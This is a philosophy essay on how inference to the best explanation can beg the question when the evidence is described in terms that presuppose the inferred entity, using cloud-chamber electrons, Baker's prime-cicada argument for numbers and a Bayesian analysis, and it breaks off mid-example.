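# Inference to the best explanation for unobserved entities when the evidence presupposes them

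## What inference to the best explanation is, and how it can become circular

Inference to the best explanation is the practice of accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its available rivals. Lipton (2000) gives two examples in *Inference to the Best Explanation*. A detective names a culprit whose guilt would best explain the fingerprints and the blood, and an astronomer infers that a star is moving away from the earth because its light has shifted towards the red. Lipton stresses that the astronomer could not reach this conclusion by extrapolation. Extrapolating from a hundred red-shifted stars may support a guess that the next star's light will be red-shifted too, but it cannot show that motion causes the shift.

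That is why the inference matters so much for unobserved entities, which people infer from their supposed effects and do not see directly. Electrons are a standard case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) quotes the physicist J. J. Thomson on cathode rays, which stream from the negative terminal of an evacuated tube. The rays carried negative charge and bent in electric and magnetic fields as negatively charged bodies would, so Thomson could "see no escape from the conclusion" that they were charged particles of matter.

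A simpler piece of evidence comes from the cloud chamber, a sealed box of vapour on the verge of condensing. Now and then a thin white line appears in the vapour. A physicist can report this as "an electron left this track" or as "a line of droplets formed in this chamber". Both reports may well be true, but only the second leaves open whether there are electrons. An argument for electrons that starts from the first report assumes its own conclusion.

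### The form of the inference

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described a precursor of this reasoning, which he called abduction. In his *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903) he used the word for the process by which people form a hypothesis after a surprise upsets their habits of thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* gives his scheme: someone observes a surprising fact, C; if A were true, C would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect that A is true.

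Peirce's reasoner never compares A with a rival, and ends up only suspecting that A is true. Peirce thought of abduction mainly as the way scientists come up with hypotheses, which they test afterwards. Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that the scheme fits that role rather badly, because A already appears in the second line, so anyone who reasons this way must have thought of A beforehand.

The modern version, and apparently the phrase itself, comes from a 1965 article by Gilbert Harman. Harman argued that an inference of this kind is warranted only if the reasoner can reject the competing hypotheses. He wrote very little about how to rank them, noting that one hypothesis might be simpler or more plausible than another, explain more, or be less ad hoc. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* quotes his example from science, in which a scientist who infers that atoms and sub-atomic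 particles exist is inferring the truth of an explanation for various data.

Later philosophers turned this into a scheme of four steps. Cabrera, in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, sets out several versions that differ only in detail, and they come to this:

1. F is a fact that needs explaining.
2. Hypothesis H, if true, would explain F.
3. No available rival would explain F as well as H does.
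4. Therefore H is true (or, in the more cautious versions, probably true).

The fact in step 1 is called the explanandum, and the statements that explain it are the explanans. In the cloud chamber, the explanandum is that a line of droplets formed. The explanans is that an electron crossed the chamber, that a fast charged particle leaves charged atoms along its path, and that vapour condenses on charged atoms. Rival explanations might include a falling speck of dust or another kind of charged particle.

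It helps to be precise about what needs explaining. Lipton observes that people often ask why one thing happened rather than another, and that a good explanation must then identify what made the difference. The state of the vapour explains why droplets formed at all but not why they formed in a line rather than a diffuse fog, which the electron hypothesis does explain.

### Why the explanandum has to come first

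Step 1 requires a reasoner to accept the explanandum, at least provisionally, before taking the other steps, because someone who doubts that a thing happened has no reason to look for its explanation. Philosophers have mostly argued about the other steps, which concern what counts as an explanation and what makes one better than another. Bangu (2008), in *Inference to the Best Explanation and Mathematical Realism*, calls the requirement in step 1 trivial but shows how much depends on it. Bangu takes the point from Mary Leng, who had used it to show why nobody can prove that numbers exist by explaining one mathematical fact with another. Someone who doubts that numbers exist also doubts the mathematical fact being explained.

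When the explanandum is "an electron left this track", the four steps start from a presupposing description, which is a report of the evidence that can be true only if the disputed entity exists. Anyone who grants step 1 has already granted the conclusion that there was an electron, so a doubter will reasonably reject step 1.

Step 3 also goes wrong. A speck of dust could not explain why an electron left a track, because dust is not an electron, and the same holds for every other rival. The electron hypothesis wins only because the wording of the evidence ruled out its rivals in advance.

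"A line of droplets formed in this chamber" is a neutral description of the same evidence, which both believers and doubters can accept, so the inference can start from it. The inference may also fail, because it now requires a reason to reject the dust hypothesis, for example that dust falls slowly and would not produce a whole line at once. The argument supports electrons if it still works with this neutral description, but not if it works only with the first wording.

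Lipton describes a benign kind of circular explanation that is easy to confuse with the vicious kind. A star's motion explains its red-shift, and the red-shift is the astronomer's main reason for believing in the motion. Lipton calls such explanations "self-evidencing", and he seems right that the circle is benign. The astronomer can compare the star's spectrum with that of a laboratory lamp and record the shift without any opinion about what moves. The circle would be vicious if the astronomer recorded the shift as "light stretched by the star's recession", because that description already assumes the motion.

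### How evidence can presuppose an entity

An assumption that an entity exists is easiest to see in the wording of a report, but even there it can be missed. "An electron left this track" plainly assumes that electrons exist. The assumption in "The chamber detected twelve events" is harder to notice, because "detected" implies that there was something to detect. The remedy is to reword the report until someone who doubts that the entity exists would accept it.

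A calculation can also introduce an assumption. Suppose the chamber sits in a magnetic field of strength *B*, and the line of droplets curves. A physicist can measure the radius *r* of the curve with a ruler on the photograph, without assuming that electrons exist. The physicist then reports a momentum, using the formula *p* = *qBr* for a body of charge *q* moving at right angles to the field. The report doesn't mention electrons, but the number describes something only if a body with charge *q* travelled along that line. If the true charge was twice as large, the true momentum was too, even though the line of droplets is the same.

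This is a theory-dependent measurement, meaning that the physicist uses the theory under test to calculate the result. The doubter can still accept the radius, and can also accept that if a body with one unit of charge made this line, it had a certain momentum.

Selection is the hardest of these to spot, because every individual report can be accurate. An assistant might go through 10,000 photographs, keep the 50 in which a thin line curves the way a negative charge would, and discard the rest as spoiled. The report "All 50 photographs show a thin line curving to the left" is worded neutrally, and anyone can check it with a ruler. But it would be just as true if electrons did not exist, as long as something had produced 50 such lines among the 10,000. The assistant used the hypothesis to choose the evidence, so a fair restatement has to include the selection rule and the 9,950 discarded photographs.

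Lipton mentions a related worry, that data should count for less when a scientist built the hypothesis to fit them than when the hypothesis correctly predicted them. The photographs are the reverse case, because the assistant shapes the data to suit the hypothesis. In both cases, the fit between data and hypothesis is much less impressive than it looks.

These faults differ in severity. A description that presupposes the entity stops the inference at step 1. A theory-dependent measurement gives a doubter only a conditional conclusion, which may still be useful. Selected evidence presupposes the entity only in a loose sense, because the report does not imply that the entity exists, but the selection reduces the evidence's weight.

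All of them can occur in research on artificial neural networks. These networks turn an input, such as a sentence, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. The list that a layer computes for a given input is called an activation. Researchers can read all these numbers, so activations are not in dispute. Many researchers also claim that the network has features, which are properties it represents internally, such as "this text is in French", usually as directions in the space of its activations. The description "the French feature switched on" presupposes that such a feature exists. A neutral description would be that a certain quantity, calculated from the activations, was high for these French sentences and low for those English ones. But even that quantity may come from a tool designed on the assumption that features exist (the sparse autoencoder is the best-known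 example), and someone may have picked the sentences after guessing what the feature was.

### Objections that lie elsewhere

Critics have also raised a different charge of circularity, against attempts to show that inference to the best explanation is reliable. In the 1980s Richard Boyd argued that scientific method depends throughout on accepted theories, that it works remarkably well, and that the best explanation of its success is that those theories are approximately true. He concluded that inference to the best explanation must be reliable, since scientists mostly arrived at the theories by using it. Larry Laudan and Arthur Fine replied that Boyd had used the same form of reasoning he was trying to defend.

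Stathis Psillos answered them by distinguishing two kinds of circularity. An argument is premise-circular if its conclusion is among its premises, which is always vicious. It is rule-circular if it uses a rule of inference to support a conclusion about that same rule, which Psillos thinks need not be vicious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests the idea on an imaginary community that always infers the worst explanation. Its theories constantly fail, and the worst explanation of this failure is that the community's rule is reliable, so the community infers that it is. Psillos can exclude this case because he also requires that nobody have reason to distrust the rule, but nobody has given a clear answer to how many false conclusions a rule may produce before people have such a reason.

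We can assess the electron argument without settling this dispute. "An electron left this track, so electrons exist" is premise-circular, and defending the rule would not fix that. "A line of droplets formed, and an electron would explain it best" uses the rule without making any claim about it. Rewording the evidence removes premise-circularity but not rule-circularity, which is a good sign that they are separate problems.

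Bas van Fraassen's bad-set objection concerns step 3. Scientists can compare only the hypotheses that somebody has thought of. If the true one is not among them, the winner is merely "the best of a bad lot". For example, the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, can leave a very similar line in a cloud chamber, but nobody had considered it as a candidate until the 1930s. Van Fraassen argues that to trust the winner, scientists must assume they are good at including the truth among their candidates, and he sees no reason to believe they are.

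Defenders have several replies, none of them complete. One is to add "none of the above" to the list, which guarantees that the list contains a truth. But that hypothesis predicts nothing in particular, so it can hardly compete as an explanation. Psillos and Lipton appeal to background knowledge, which cuts the possible explanations down to a few serious ones before any ranking starts. Scientists surely do proceed this way, but background knowledge can mislead them. In Cabrera's own example, for about twenty years physicists resisted Einstein's 1905 hypothesis that light comes in particles, because their background knowledge indicated that light was a wave.

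Lipton also requires the best explanation to be good enough in its own right, though there is no agreed measure of "good enough". Theo Kuipers weakens the conclusion instead. If H explains the evidence better than its rivals, he infers only that H is closer to the truth than they are. This looks like the most secure of the replies, but it gives up the claim that H is true.

Whether or not these replies succeed, the bad-set objection applies even when the evidence is described in neutral terms. Considering more rival explanations would help against that objection, but it would not remove the circularity when the evidence is described in a way that already assumes electrons exist.

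The last objection is that observation is theory-laden. Pierre Duhem suggested a similar idea early in the twentieth century, and Norwood Russell Hanson and Thomas Kuhn made it famous around 1960. Part of their claim is that training affects what people perceive. A trained physicist may see particle tracks in a photograph where a visitor sees scratches and fog, and may miss a line that training gave no reason to expect. This can corrupt the evidence even when it is described in neutral words, so a natural precaution is to have the photographs read by machines or by people with no stake in the result.

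The other part is about meaning, and it is more closely related to the problem of circularity. If the words of any observation report get some of their meaning from theory, perhaps no description is neutral. Even "a line of droplets" assumes that the white specks are liquid. But a neutral description only has to be free of the theory in dispute. People who disagree about electrons can agree about droplets, and if somebody doubted the droplets, the two sides could fall back on white specks in a photograph. Such common ground may not always be available. Some philosophers argue that we should believe in numbers because they help to explain why certain cicadas have life cycles of a prime number of years. Bangu doubts that someone who believes in numbers can state that fact about cicadas in words a doubter would accept.

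## Prime-numbered cicada life cycles: a disputed argument for the existence of numbers

Periodical cicadas are North American insects that live underground as larvae for either 13 or 17 years, depending on the subspecies, and then emerge for a short time as adults. Both 13 and 17 are prime, meaning that each is divisible only by 1 and itself. In 2005 the philosopher Alan Baker argued that these insects give us the same kind of reason to believe in numbers that we have to believe in electrons. He claimed that the best explanation of the cicadas' periods relies on facts about prime numbers, so we should accept that prime numbers exist.

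Numbers, if they exist, differ from electrons in that they have no location and cause nothing, so no instrument could detect them. Philosophers call such things abstract. A platonist about mathematics believes that abstract mathematical objects exist, and a nominalist denies it.

### Why the argument starts from insects

A platonist could argue more briefly that there is a prime number between 5 and 10, so there are numbers. But a nominalist can accept the inference and reject the premise, as Baker points out in *Mathematical Explanation in Science* (2009). Explaining one mathematical fact by another doesn't help either, as Leng pointed out in 2005, because the nominalist disputes both. The platonist needs evidence that a nominalist already accepts, and facts about the physical world are the obvious candidates.

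W. V. O. Quine and Hilary Putnam had looked there before. Scientists cannot state their best theories without mathematics, so, they argued, anyone who accepts the theories should also accept the mathematical objects in them. Critics such as Penelope Maddy replied that scientists also rely on frictionless slopes and continuous fluids, which nobody believes in. In the early 2000s a nominalist, Joseph Melia, and a platonist, Mark Colyvan, came to agree on what was missing. It is not enough that scientists need to mention mathematical objects. The objects must also help to explain something. Baker calls the resulting argument the enhanced indispensability argument:

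1. If an entity plays an indispensable explanatory role in our best scientific theories, we ought to believe that it exists.
2. Mathematical objects play such a role.
3. So we ought to believe that mathematical objects exist.

Premise 1 relies on inference to the best explanation, and the argument is aimed at people who already use that inference to justify believing in unobserved particles. Baker uses the cicadas as evidence for premise 2.

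### The explanation, premise by premise

Baker lays out the biologists' explanation in five steps:

1. It is an evolutionary advantage to have a life cycle that seldom coincides with the cycles of other organisms nearby.
2. Prime periods coincide with other periods less than non-prime periods do.
3. So organisms with periodic life cycles are likely to evolve prime periods.
4. In a certain type of ecosystem, biological constraints limit cicadas to periods of 14 to 18 years.
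5. So cicadas in that type of ecosystem are likely to evolve 17-year periods.

Step 1 is biological. Cicadas that emerge with a predator get eaten, and those that emerge with another subspecies may mate with it and produce offspring whose life cycles match neither parent's population.

Step 2 is a theorem of number theory. If a cicada and a predator emerge together this year, they will next do so after the least common multiple of their periods, the smallest number that both periods divide. For each of the five cicada periods that step 4 allows, the table gives the years until the next meeting with predators of various periods.

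| Cicada period | 2-year predator | 3-year | 4-year | 5-year | 6-year | 7-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 42 | 28 | 70 | 42 | 14 |
| 15 | 30 | 15 | 60 | 15 | 30 | 105 |
| 16 | 16 | 48 | 16 | 80 | 48 | 112 |
| 17 | 34 | 51 | 68 | 85 | 102 | 119 |
| 18 | 18 | 18 | 36 | 90 | 18 | 126 |

An 18-year cicada would do slightly better than a 17-year one against five-year and seven-year predators, but far worse against the others. Baker's 2005 paper derives the general result from two lemmas. The first is that the least common multiple of *m* and *n* is as large as it can be exactly when *m* and *n* are coprime (share no factor except 1). The second is that a number *m* is coprime with every other number below 2*m* exactly when *m* is prime. So a 17-year cicada goes the longest possible time, 17 × *n* years, between meetings with any predator whose period *n* is below 34 years and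 not 17.

The explanation depends on the limits in step 4, because 13 and 19 are also prime and only the limits exclude them. (For the 13-year cicadas, Baker's original version used a range of 12 to 15 years.) It also assumes that the predators and cicadas emerge in the same year at the start. If a four-year predator misses a 12-year cicada once, it will always miss it, but it will eventually meet a 13-year cicada. Whether the periods evolved this way is a question for biologists. The philosophers mostly take the explanation as given, and Bangu finds it very convincing.

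### Bangu's objection

Bangu's objection concerns the fact to be explained. Baker's 2005 paper is slightly unclear about what that fact is, since Baker asks in one place why the periods are prime and in another why cicadas have the period they do. Bangu treats the question about primeness as basic because its answer, together with the ecological limits, also settles the particular number of years. Primeness is also what puzzled the biologists.

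So the explanandum is "the life-cycle period of cicadas is prime". Bangu finds four elements in this sentence:

- a physical thing, namely the stretch of time between two successive appearances of the cicadas;
- a description that applies to it, "life-cycle period in years";
- a number that goes with the description, such as 13;
- a mathematical property of that number, primeness.

Primeness is a property of numbers, not of insects or stretches of time. The claim that cicada life cycles are prime therefore means that the number of years in a cicada's life cycle is prime, which cannot be true unless there is such a number. Anyone who accepts this claim as the fact to be explained has already accepted that numbers exist, so Baker's argument begs the question.

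"The period is prime" is a presupposing description, like "an electron left this track" in the cloud chamber example. It is harder to recognise as one because it sounds like a remark about insects. Bangu sees nothing wrong with biologists saying it, since they are not trying to prove that numbers exist. A philosopher who is trying to prove this cannot use the description as evidence, because it already presupposes numbers.

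Bangu thinks the problem extends beyond this example. If the platonist treats the mathematical part of the explanandum as true, the argument begs the question. If the platonist suspends judgement about that part, they cannot assert the whole explanandum, so inference to the best explanation has no fact to explain. The platonist could instead choose an explanandum with no mathematics in it, but Bangu says they would then need a further argument that mathematics could be relevant to it.

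### Baker's reply

Baker's reply in 2009 grants that the objection "has some force" and starts again from different data. One subspecies has a life cycle of 13 years and the other has a life cycle of 17 years. These sentences contain numerals, but a nominalist can restate them without referring to numbers, using first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not", together with a sign for identity. The simplest case is "the number of *F*s is 2", which becomes

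∃*x*∃*y*(*Fx* ∧ *Fy* ∧ *x* ≠ *y* ∧ ∀*z*(*Fz* → (*z* = *x* ∨ *z* = *y*))).

In words, there is an *F*, there is a different *F*, and every *F* is one of those two. The same method works for 13 or 17 if *F* stands for "year between one emergence and the next". The resulting sentence is long and tedious, but it refers only to years.

"The number of *F*s is prime" cannot be restated this way. There are infinitely many primes, so the restatement would be an infinitely long sentence ("there are 2 *F*s, or 3, or 5, or 7, or …"), which first-order logic does not allow. Baker therefore distinguishes two ways a sentence can be free of mathematics. It may contain no mathematical words, or it may contain some that a paraphrase can remove. "There are 13 years between emergences" is free of mathematics in the second, weaker sense, and Baker argues that this is enough to make it common ground, whereas "the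 period is prime" is not free of mathematics in either sense.

He then needs a route from the neutral data to the disputed claim, and proposes this one:

1. Start with the data *D*: the periods are 13 and 17 years.
2. Put forward a tentative hypothesis *H*: both periods are prime.
3. Find an explanation *E* of *H* that also extends to an explanation *E*\* of *D*.
4. Establish that *E*\* is the best explanation of *D*.
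5. Conclude that we ought to believe *E*\*, and therefore *E*.
6. Observe that *D* and *E* together imply *H*.
7. Conclude that we ought to believe *H*.

In the cicada case, *E* is the explanation of why periodic organisms evolve prime periods, and adding the ecological limits for each subspecies turns it into *E*\*. Nobody has to believe *H* before step 7, and Baker would have withdrawn it if the search for an explanation had failed. He calls this a form of bootstrapping. He says one could skip steps 2 and 3 and go straight from the data to *E*\*, but that this would fit less well with what biologists did, since they began by wondering why the periods were prime.

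This answers the charge of begging the question, because the inference now starts from sentences that a nominalist accepts, and primeness enters only as part of the explanation. The argument therefore depends entirely on step 4, which requires this to be the best explanation of the neutral data.

Baker also answers the worry about relevance. He points out that facts about electrons help explain the traces in a cloud chamber, even though a physicist can describe the traces without mentioning electrons. So an explanation need not always share its vocabulary with what it explains. He adds that data such as "13 years" do contain a mathematical word, even if they could be restated without it, so it is not very mysterious that a mathematical theory should bear on them.

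The electron comparison is fair, but it only removes an obstacle to the argument. Physicists can also describe how an electron produces a trace. Nobody has a comparable account of how the number 17 affects a cicada, and since numbers cause nothing, the account would have to be of a quite different kind. The remark about removable words seems weaker still. The nominalist accepts "13 years" precisely because a paraphrase can remove the numeral, but that leaves no mathematical word to make number theory relevant.

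### Whether the explanation still wins

Juha Saatsi pressed the point about step 4 in correspondence with Baker, arguing that the biologists' theory only has to explain why the periods are 13 or 17 years, not why they are prime. One could do that with sticks, by laying a row of 13-unit sticks beside a row of 14-unit sticks and seeing how far the rows run before they are level again. Repeating this with other lengths close to 13, and then doing the same for 17, shows that 13 and 17 need longer rows than their neighbours do. A cicada with either period will therefore seldom coincide with organisms of similar period.

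Chris Daly and Simon Langford proposed asking instead why the life cycle has this duration rather than another. Their answer is that certain other creatures in the cicadas' habitat had cycles of certain durations, and the cicadas' duration minimised encounters with them. On this view, the numbers are only a convenient way of referring to durations.

One of Baker's several answers is that both proposals conflict with scientific practice, because biologists were puzzled by the periods only once they noticed that both were prime. Their reaction is good evidence about where the question came from, but a nominalist can accept that evidence without believing that the periods have a property called primeness. Saatsi replied that perhaps someone should tell the biologists that primeness is not indispensable to the explanation.

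Another answer relies on the idea of coincidence, which Baker, following David Owens, defines as a compound event whose parts have independent causal explanations. One ecological history might explain the 13-year period and another the 17-year period, but together they would not explain why both periods are prime. That is true, but "both periods are prime" is *H*, the claim that Baker has agreed not to assume. He seems to see the difficulty, since he concedes in a footnote that even calling the shared primeness a coincidence arguably begs the question by treating primeness as a real property that the periods share.

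The most important objection is about generality. The theorem covers both subspecies and also yields a prediction for other organisms with periodic life cycles. With sticks, each case needs a separate demonstration, and Baker says these demonstrations permit no predictions about other ranges or species.

This underrates the rivals. A nominalist can say that in both subspecies natural selection favoured the period that coincided least with others. This single explanation, already present in Daly and Langford's proposal, covers both periods without mentioning primes. It also yields predictions, because one can lay out sticks for any range of periods. If some insect could only have a period of 24 to 28 years, step 3 of Baker's explanation would give no guidance, because there is no prime in that range. Comparing sticks would still favour 25, which shares a factor other than 1 only with 5, 10,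 15 and 20 among the shorter periods. A platonist can get the same answer from number theory by using the lemma about coprime numbers, without appealing to primeness.

Baker also objects that the stick method is laborious, which makes it hard to be sure that every arrangement has been tried. This isn't very serious for cicadas, because comparing each period from 14 to 18 years with every shorter one takes fewer than a hundred trials, and thirty of them are already in the table above. His objection to the ecological histories is stronger. Nobody will probably ever know enough about the cicadas' past to explain their exact periods that way, so he calls this kind of explanation a competitor "only in theory, not in practice". A nominalist may reply that knowing some such history exists is enough.

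The theorem, unlike the sticks, provides a reason that covers every case at once. The value of such a reason depends on whether it reveals something further about cicadas or only makes it easier for people to see what is going on. Knowles and Saatsi (2021), in *Mathematics and Explanatory Generality*, argue for the latter. They analyse explanations as information about how one thing would have differed if another had, and conclude that mathematics contributes to generality only by making such information "easier to grasp and reason with for creatures like us". If they are right, the advantage is real but gives no reason to believe in numbers. Cat and Walker, in *The Enhanced Enhanced Indispensability Argument*, report a growing consensus that explanations which help only in this way have no bearing on what exists.

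The nominalist may not even have to give up primeness. Rizza (2011), in *Magicicada, mathematical realism and mathematical explanation*, claims that the cicada explanation works without any commitment to mathematical objects. One might begin by noting that a run of 17 years cannot be divided into equal blocks longer than one year and shorter than the whole run, whereas a run of 15 years can be divided into blocks of three or five. This is a statement about stretches of time, and it is true exactly because 17 is prime and 15 is not. A strict nominalist may doubt that it is acceptable, since it covers every way of dividing the years and so goes beyond the logic that Baker used for his data. But it still illustrates a difficulty for the platonist, who wants primeness to be impossible to paraphrase because otherwise numbers are not indispensable. The harder primeness is to paraphrase, the less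 a nominalist will accept it as evidence.

When the data are described neutrally, the explanation in terms of primes is at best slightly better than comparing cases one by one. It is more general and more convenient, but it is not the only viable explanation, though it seemed to be when the question was why the periods are prime.

Baker later tried to strengthen step 4 by appealing to simplicity. In *Parsimony And Inference To The Best Mathematical Explanation* (2016), he argues that stronger mathematics allows explanations of the cicadas' periods that assume less about the physical world. Molinini, Pataut and Sereni (2016), in *Indispensability and explanation*, explain that the stronger mathematics lets biologists avoid supposing that there were kinds of predator for which they have no direct evidence. This is a better argument than the one from generality, because a nominalist also has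 reason to avoid assuming unobserved predators. Pataut objected that there is no principled limit to how much extra mathematics the proofs might require, and that it is unclear how a formal derivation could add to the case for numbers. One might also ask whether patient work with sticks would let biologists avoid the same assumption, at least over the small range of periods that cicadas can have.

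### Labels, fictions and causes

Even if the explanation that uses primes is the best one, the mathematics in it may not explain anything. Melia's example is two objects that are 7/11 of a metre apart. The number only labels, or "indexes", the distance, and nobody thinks the objects are that far apart because of some relation they have to the number. Daly and Langford defended the indexing view in *Mathematical explanation and indispensability arguments* (2009). Baker and Colyvan replied in *Indexing And Mathematical Explanation* (2011) that the proposal is "at best a sketch" and looks plausible only in simple cases.

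Mark Steiner suggested in 1978 that mathematics helps explain a physical fact only if, once the physics is removed, what remains explains a mathematical truth. Baker thinks the cicada case probably fails this test, since the proofs of the two lemmas are not particularly explanatory, but he rejects the test and offers the honeycomb as a counterexample. In 1999 Thomas Hales proved that hexagons divide a flat surface into equal cells with the least total length of wall, and biologists use this result to explain why bees build hexagonal cells. The biologists neither know nor care how the proof goes, so whether it is explanatory can hardly matter to them. Baker admits he cannot demonstrate that the mathematics explains anything in the cicada case, but he thinks the burden of proof lies with the nominalist, because biologists talk as if the mathematics is explanatory.

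Leng accepts that the cicada explanation is a genuine and indispensable mathematical explanation, but denies that it gives us a reason to believe in numbers. She argues that the explanation succeeds because the sequence of years has the structure that number theory describes, and because the assumptions of number theory imply that 13 and 17 are prime. Both could be true even if number theory were a useful fiction.

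Baker replies with an example from physics. When an electron decay seems to lose energy, physicists say that an undetected neutrino carried the energy away. They could not offer this explanation while claiming only that neutrinos would account for the loss *if* they existed. Descriptions are different, because someone can say that a rock looks like a dragon's head without believing in dragons. But Baker knows of no accepted explanation in which an admitted fiction plays the key role, and he challenges nominalists to find one.

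This is a reasonable challenge, but the comparison with neutrinos assumes that numbers explain things in the same way neutrinos do. A neutrino explains the missing energy by carrying it away, so if there was no neutrino, nothing carried the energy away. A number does not act on a cicada in any such way. Busch and Morrison (2016) build a general objection on this difference in *Should scientific realists be platonists?* They argue that philosophers who believe in unobserved particles infer them from causal explanations. The enhanced argument is supposed to persuade these philosophers with their own form of reasoning, but if that reasoning covers only causal explanations, it cannot lead them to numbers.

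Colyvan had anticipated a similar objection. He pointed out that people believe in planets and black holes too far away for any signal from them to have reached us, and that Mendeleev had good reason to believe in germanium before anyone had found it. Neither belief seems to rest on a causal explanation. Busch and Morrison answer that other kinds of reasoning account for both. Everything astronomers have observed has mass, so they can expect the same of objects further out. Mendeleev relied on a periodic law and estimated germanium's atomic weight by averaging those of four neighbouring elements. Neither kind of reasoning supports the existence of numbers, which have no mass and no place in the periodic table.

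They also disagree with Baker about the burden of proof. Scientific realists believe in electrons but not in frictionless planes, though successful theories mention both, because they ask what each thing contributes to a theory's success. A platonist who uses this method should have to say what numbers contribute. This seems right, and the way biologists talk does not settle what numbers contribute.

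Although Bangu raised the circularity objection, his *Indispensability, causation and explanation* (2018) defends the platonist on this point. He argues that scientists give some explanations that don't cite causes. In Newton's physics, for example, a body keeps moving uniformly because no force acts on it. Philosophers who defer to scientific practice therefore should not require explanations to be causal. Bangu notes that this only removes an objection to believing in mathematical objects and does not prove that they exist.

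### The circle in later papers

Heylen and Tump, in *The Enhanced Indispensability Argument, the Circularity Problem, and the Interpretability Strategy*, argue that Baker's 2009 reply to the circularity objection fails if Hume's Principle is analytic, that is, true simply because of what its words mean. The principle states that the number of *F*s equals the number of *G*s exactly when one can pair off the *F*s and the *G*s with none left over. This might be a problem for Baker because the years between two emergences pair off with themselves. If the principle is true by definition, it follows that those years have a number, and so that numbers exist, without any evidence from cicadas.

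In *Circularity, indispensability, and mathematical explanation in science*, Baker (2021) concedes more than he did in 2009. He grants that circularity sometimes undermines the support for the enhanced argument, and denies only that every mathematical explanation in science must suffer from it. Each example therefore has to be checked, and the cicadas are a difficult one because the question that made them famous was about primeness.

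In 2025 Sam Baron tried to argue for the existence of mathematical objects without using examples from science. His first premise is that mathematicians explain some mathematical facts by others. He argues that every explanation depends on real relations of dependence between parts of the world. So the parts of the world that mathematical explanations relate must exist, and those parts are mathematical. Baron hopes to avoid begging the question by arguing from dependence instead of from the truth of mathematical statements. Cat and Walker reply that this does not help, because the mathematical statement being explained still has to be true. A nominalist who thinks that there are no mathematical facts will deny that mathematicians explain any. Anyone who grants Baron's first premise has already granted that there are mathematical truths, so the premises about dependence add nothing to the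 argument.

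## How much evidence can support a hypothesis that its description assumes

Baker made his cicada argument fairer, but also weaker, when he replaced "the period is prime" with "the period is 13 years". We can use probability theory to calculate how much support an argument loses when its advocate replaces a description of the evidence that assumes the hypothesis with a neutral one.

The calculation treats a person's confidence in a claim as a probability between 0 and 1. P(*H*) is the person's confidence in a hypothesis *H*. P(*H* | *E*), read "the probability of *H* given *E*", is the confidence the person would have in *H* after learning *E*. It equals P(*H* and *E*) divided by P(*E*). Philosophers who model belief this way call themselves Bayesians.

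### An invented example

In the cloud chamber example, *H* is the hypothesis that electrons exist. *N* is the neutral description "a line of droplets formed in this chamber", and *D* is the presupposing description "an electron produced this line of droplets". *D* implies both *N* and *H*.

A doubter starts with P(*H*) = 0.3. If there are electrons, the probability of a line is 0.8, made up of 0.7 that an electron produces it and 0.1 that something else does. If there are no electrons, the probability of a line is 0.4. The doubter's confidence therefore divides up like this:

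| | Electrons exist | No electrons |
|---|---|---|
| An electron left a line (*D*) | 0.21 | 0 |
| Something else left a line | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| No line | 0.06 | 0.42 |

Learning *N* rules out the bottom row. The remaining cases have a total probability of 0.52, and those in which electrons exist have a probability of 0.24, so P(*H* | *N*) = 0.24 / 0.52, or about 0.46. The line is evidence for electrons, but not enough to make their existence more likely than not.

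If we treat *D* as certain, only the top left cell remains, and the probability of *H* rises to 1. Bayesians normally count evidence as confirming a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Formalizations of the Information-Dependence Template* explains. By that standard, no evidence could support *H* more strongly than *D*. The doubter can agree that P(*H* | *D*) = 1, but it is a mistake to suppose that anyone has learned *D*.

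*H* is true whenever *D* is true, so P(*D*) cannot exceed P(*H*). Anyone who doubts that there are electrons must doubt at least as much that an electron left this line. In the example, P(*D*) starts at 0.21 and should rise to 0.21 / 0.52, or about 0.40, after the doubter learns *N*. A physicist who writes *D* in the notebook treats a claim with a probability of 0.40 as certain, and this alone accounts for the rise in P(*H*) from 0.46 to 1.

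The mistake is also hard to undo, because a hypothesis with a probability of 1 keeps it whatever the physicist learns later, even from fifty photographs pointing to dust. Neutral evidence raises the probability more slowly, but later evidence can still lower it. A line is twice as likely with electrons as without them, so each new line doubles the odds on *H*, from 3:7 at the start to 6:7 after one line and 96:7 after five, which is a probability of 0.93. This assumes that the lines are independent of each other, since five lines from the same leak in the chamber would provide little more evidence than one.

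### Evidence that is itself uncertain

A physicist might object that nobody needs to be certain of *D*. People often come away from an experience fairly confident of something without being sure, as when they judge the colour of a cloth by candlelight. In the 1960s the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases:

P<sub>new</sub>(*H*) = P(*H* | *D*) × P<sub>new</sub>(*D*) + P(*H* | not-*D*) × P<sub>new</sub>(not-*D*)

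The new confidence in *H* is the average of P(*H* | *D*) and P(*H* | not-*D*), weighted by the new confidence in *D* and in not-*D*. In the example, P(*H* | *D*) is 1 and P(*H* | not-*D*) is 0.09 / 0.79, or about 0.11. If looking at the photograph makes the physicist 90% confident of *D*, confidence in *H* rises to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.11, or about 0.91.

The 0.91 comes almost entirely from the 0.9 that the physicist put in. Jeffrey's rule spreads a change in confidence from one claim to others, but it does not check whether the first change was reasonable. If all the physicist learned was that a line had formed, the right probability for *D* was 0.40.

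Even with the right probability for *D*, 0.40, the rule gives *H* a probability of 0.47 instead of 0.46. The rule is correct only if the experience leaves P(*H* | not-*D*) unchanged, but learning that there was a line rules out some of the cases in which *D* is false, and P(*H* | not-*D*) falls to about 0.10. It is safer to apply the rule to the neutral description, that there was a line. The probability of *H* then cannot rise above 0.46, however clear the photograph. If the photograph is blurred and the physicist is only 90% sure that it shows a line, the probability of *H* should be 0.9 × 0.46 + 0.1 × 0.125, or about 0.43.

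### Wright's football match

The inequality between P(*D*) and P(*H*) does not by itself show that an argument is circular, because even in a good argument, a premise that implies a conclusion is never more probable than the conclusion. Wright (2002), in *(Anti-)Sceptics Simple and Subtle*, gives an example of a good argument: Jones has eaten a large risotto of poisonous toadstools, so he has absorbed a lethal dose, so he will shortly die. Someone who had never worried about Jones could learn of the meal and so come to believe for the first time that he will die. Wright says that in such a case the justification for the premise transmits to the conclusion.

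He contrasts this with an argument that looks just like it:

1. Jones has just kicked the ball between the white posts.
2. So Jones has just scored a goal.
3. So a game of football is taking place.

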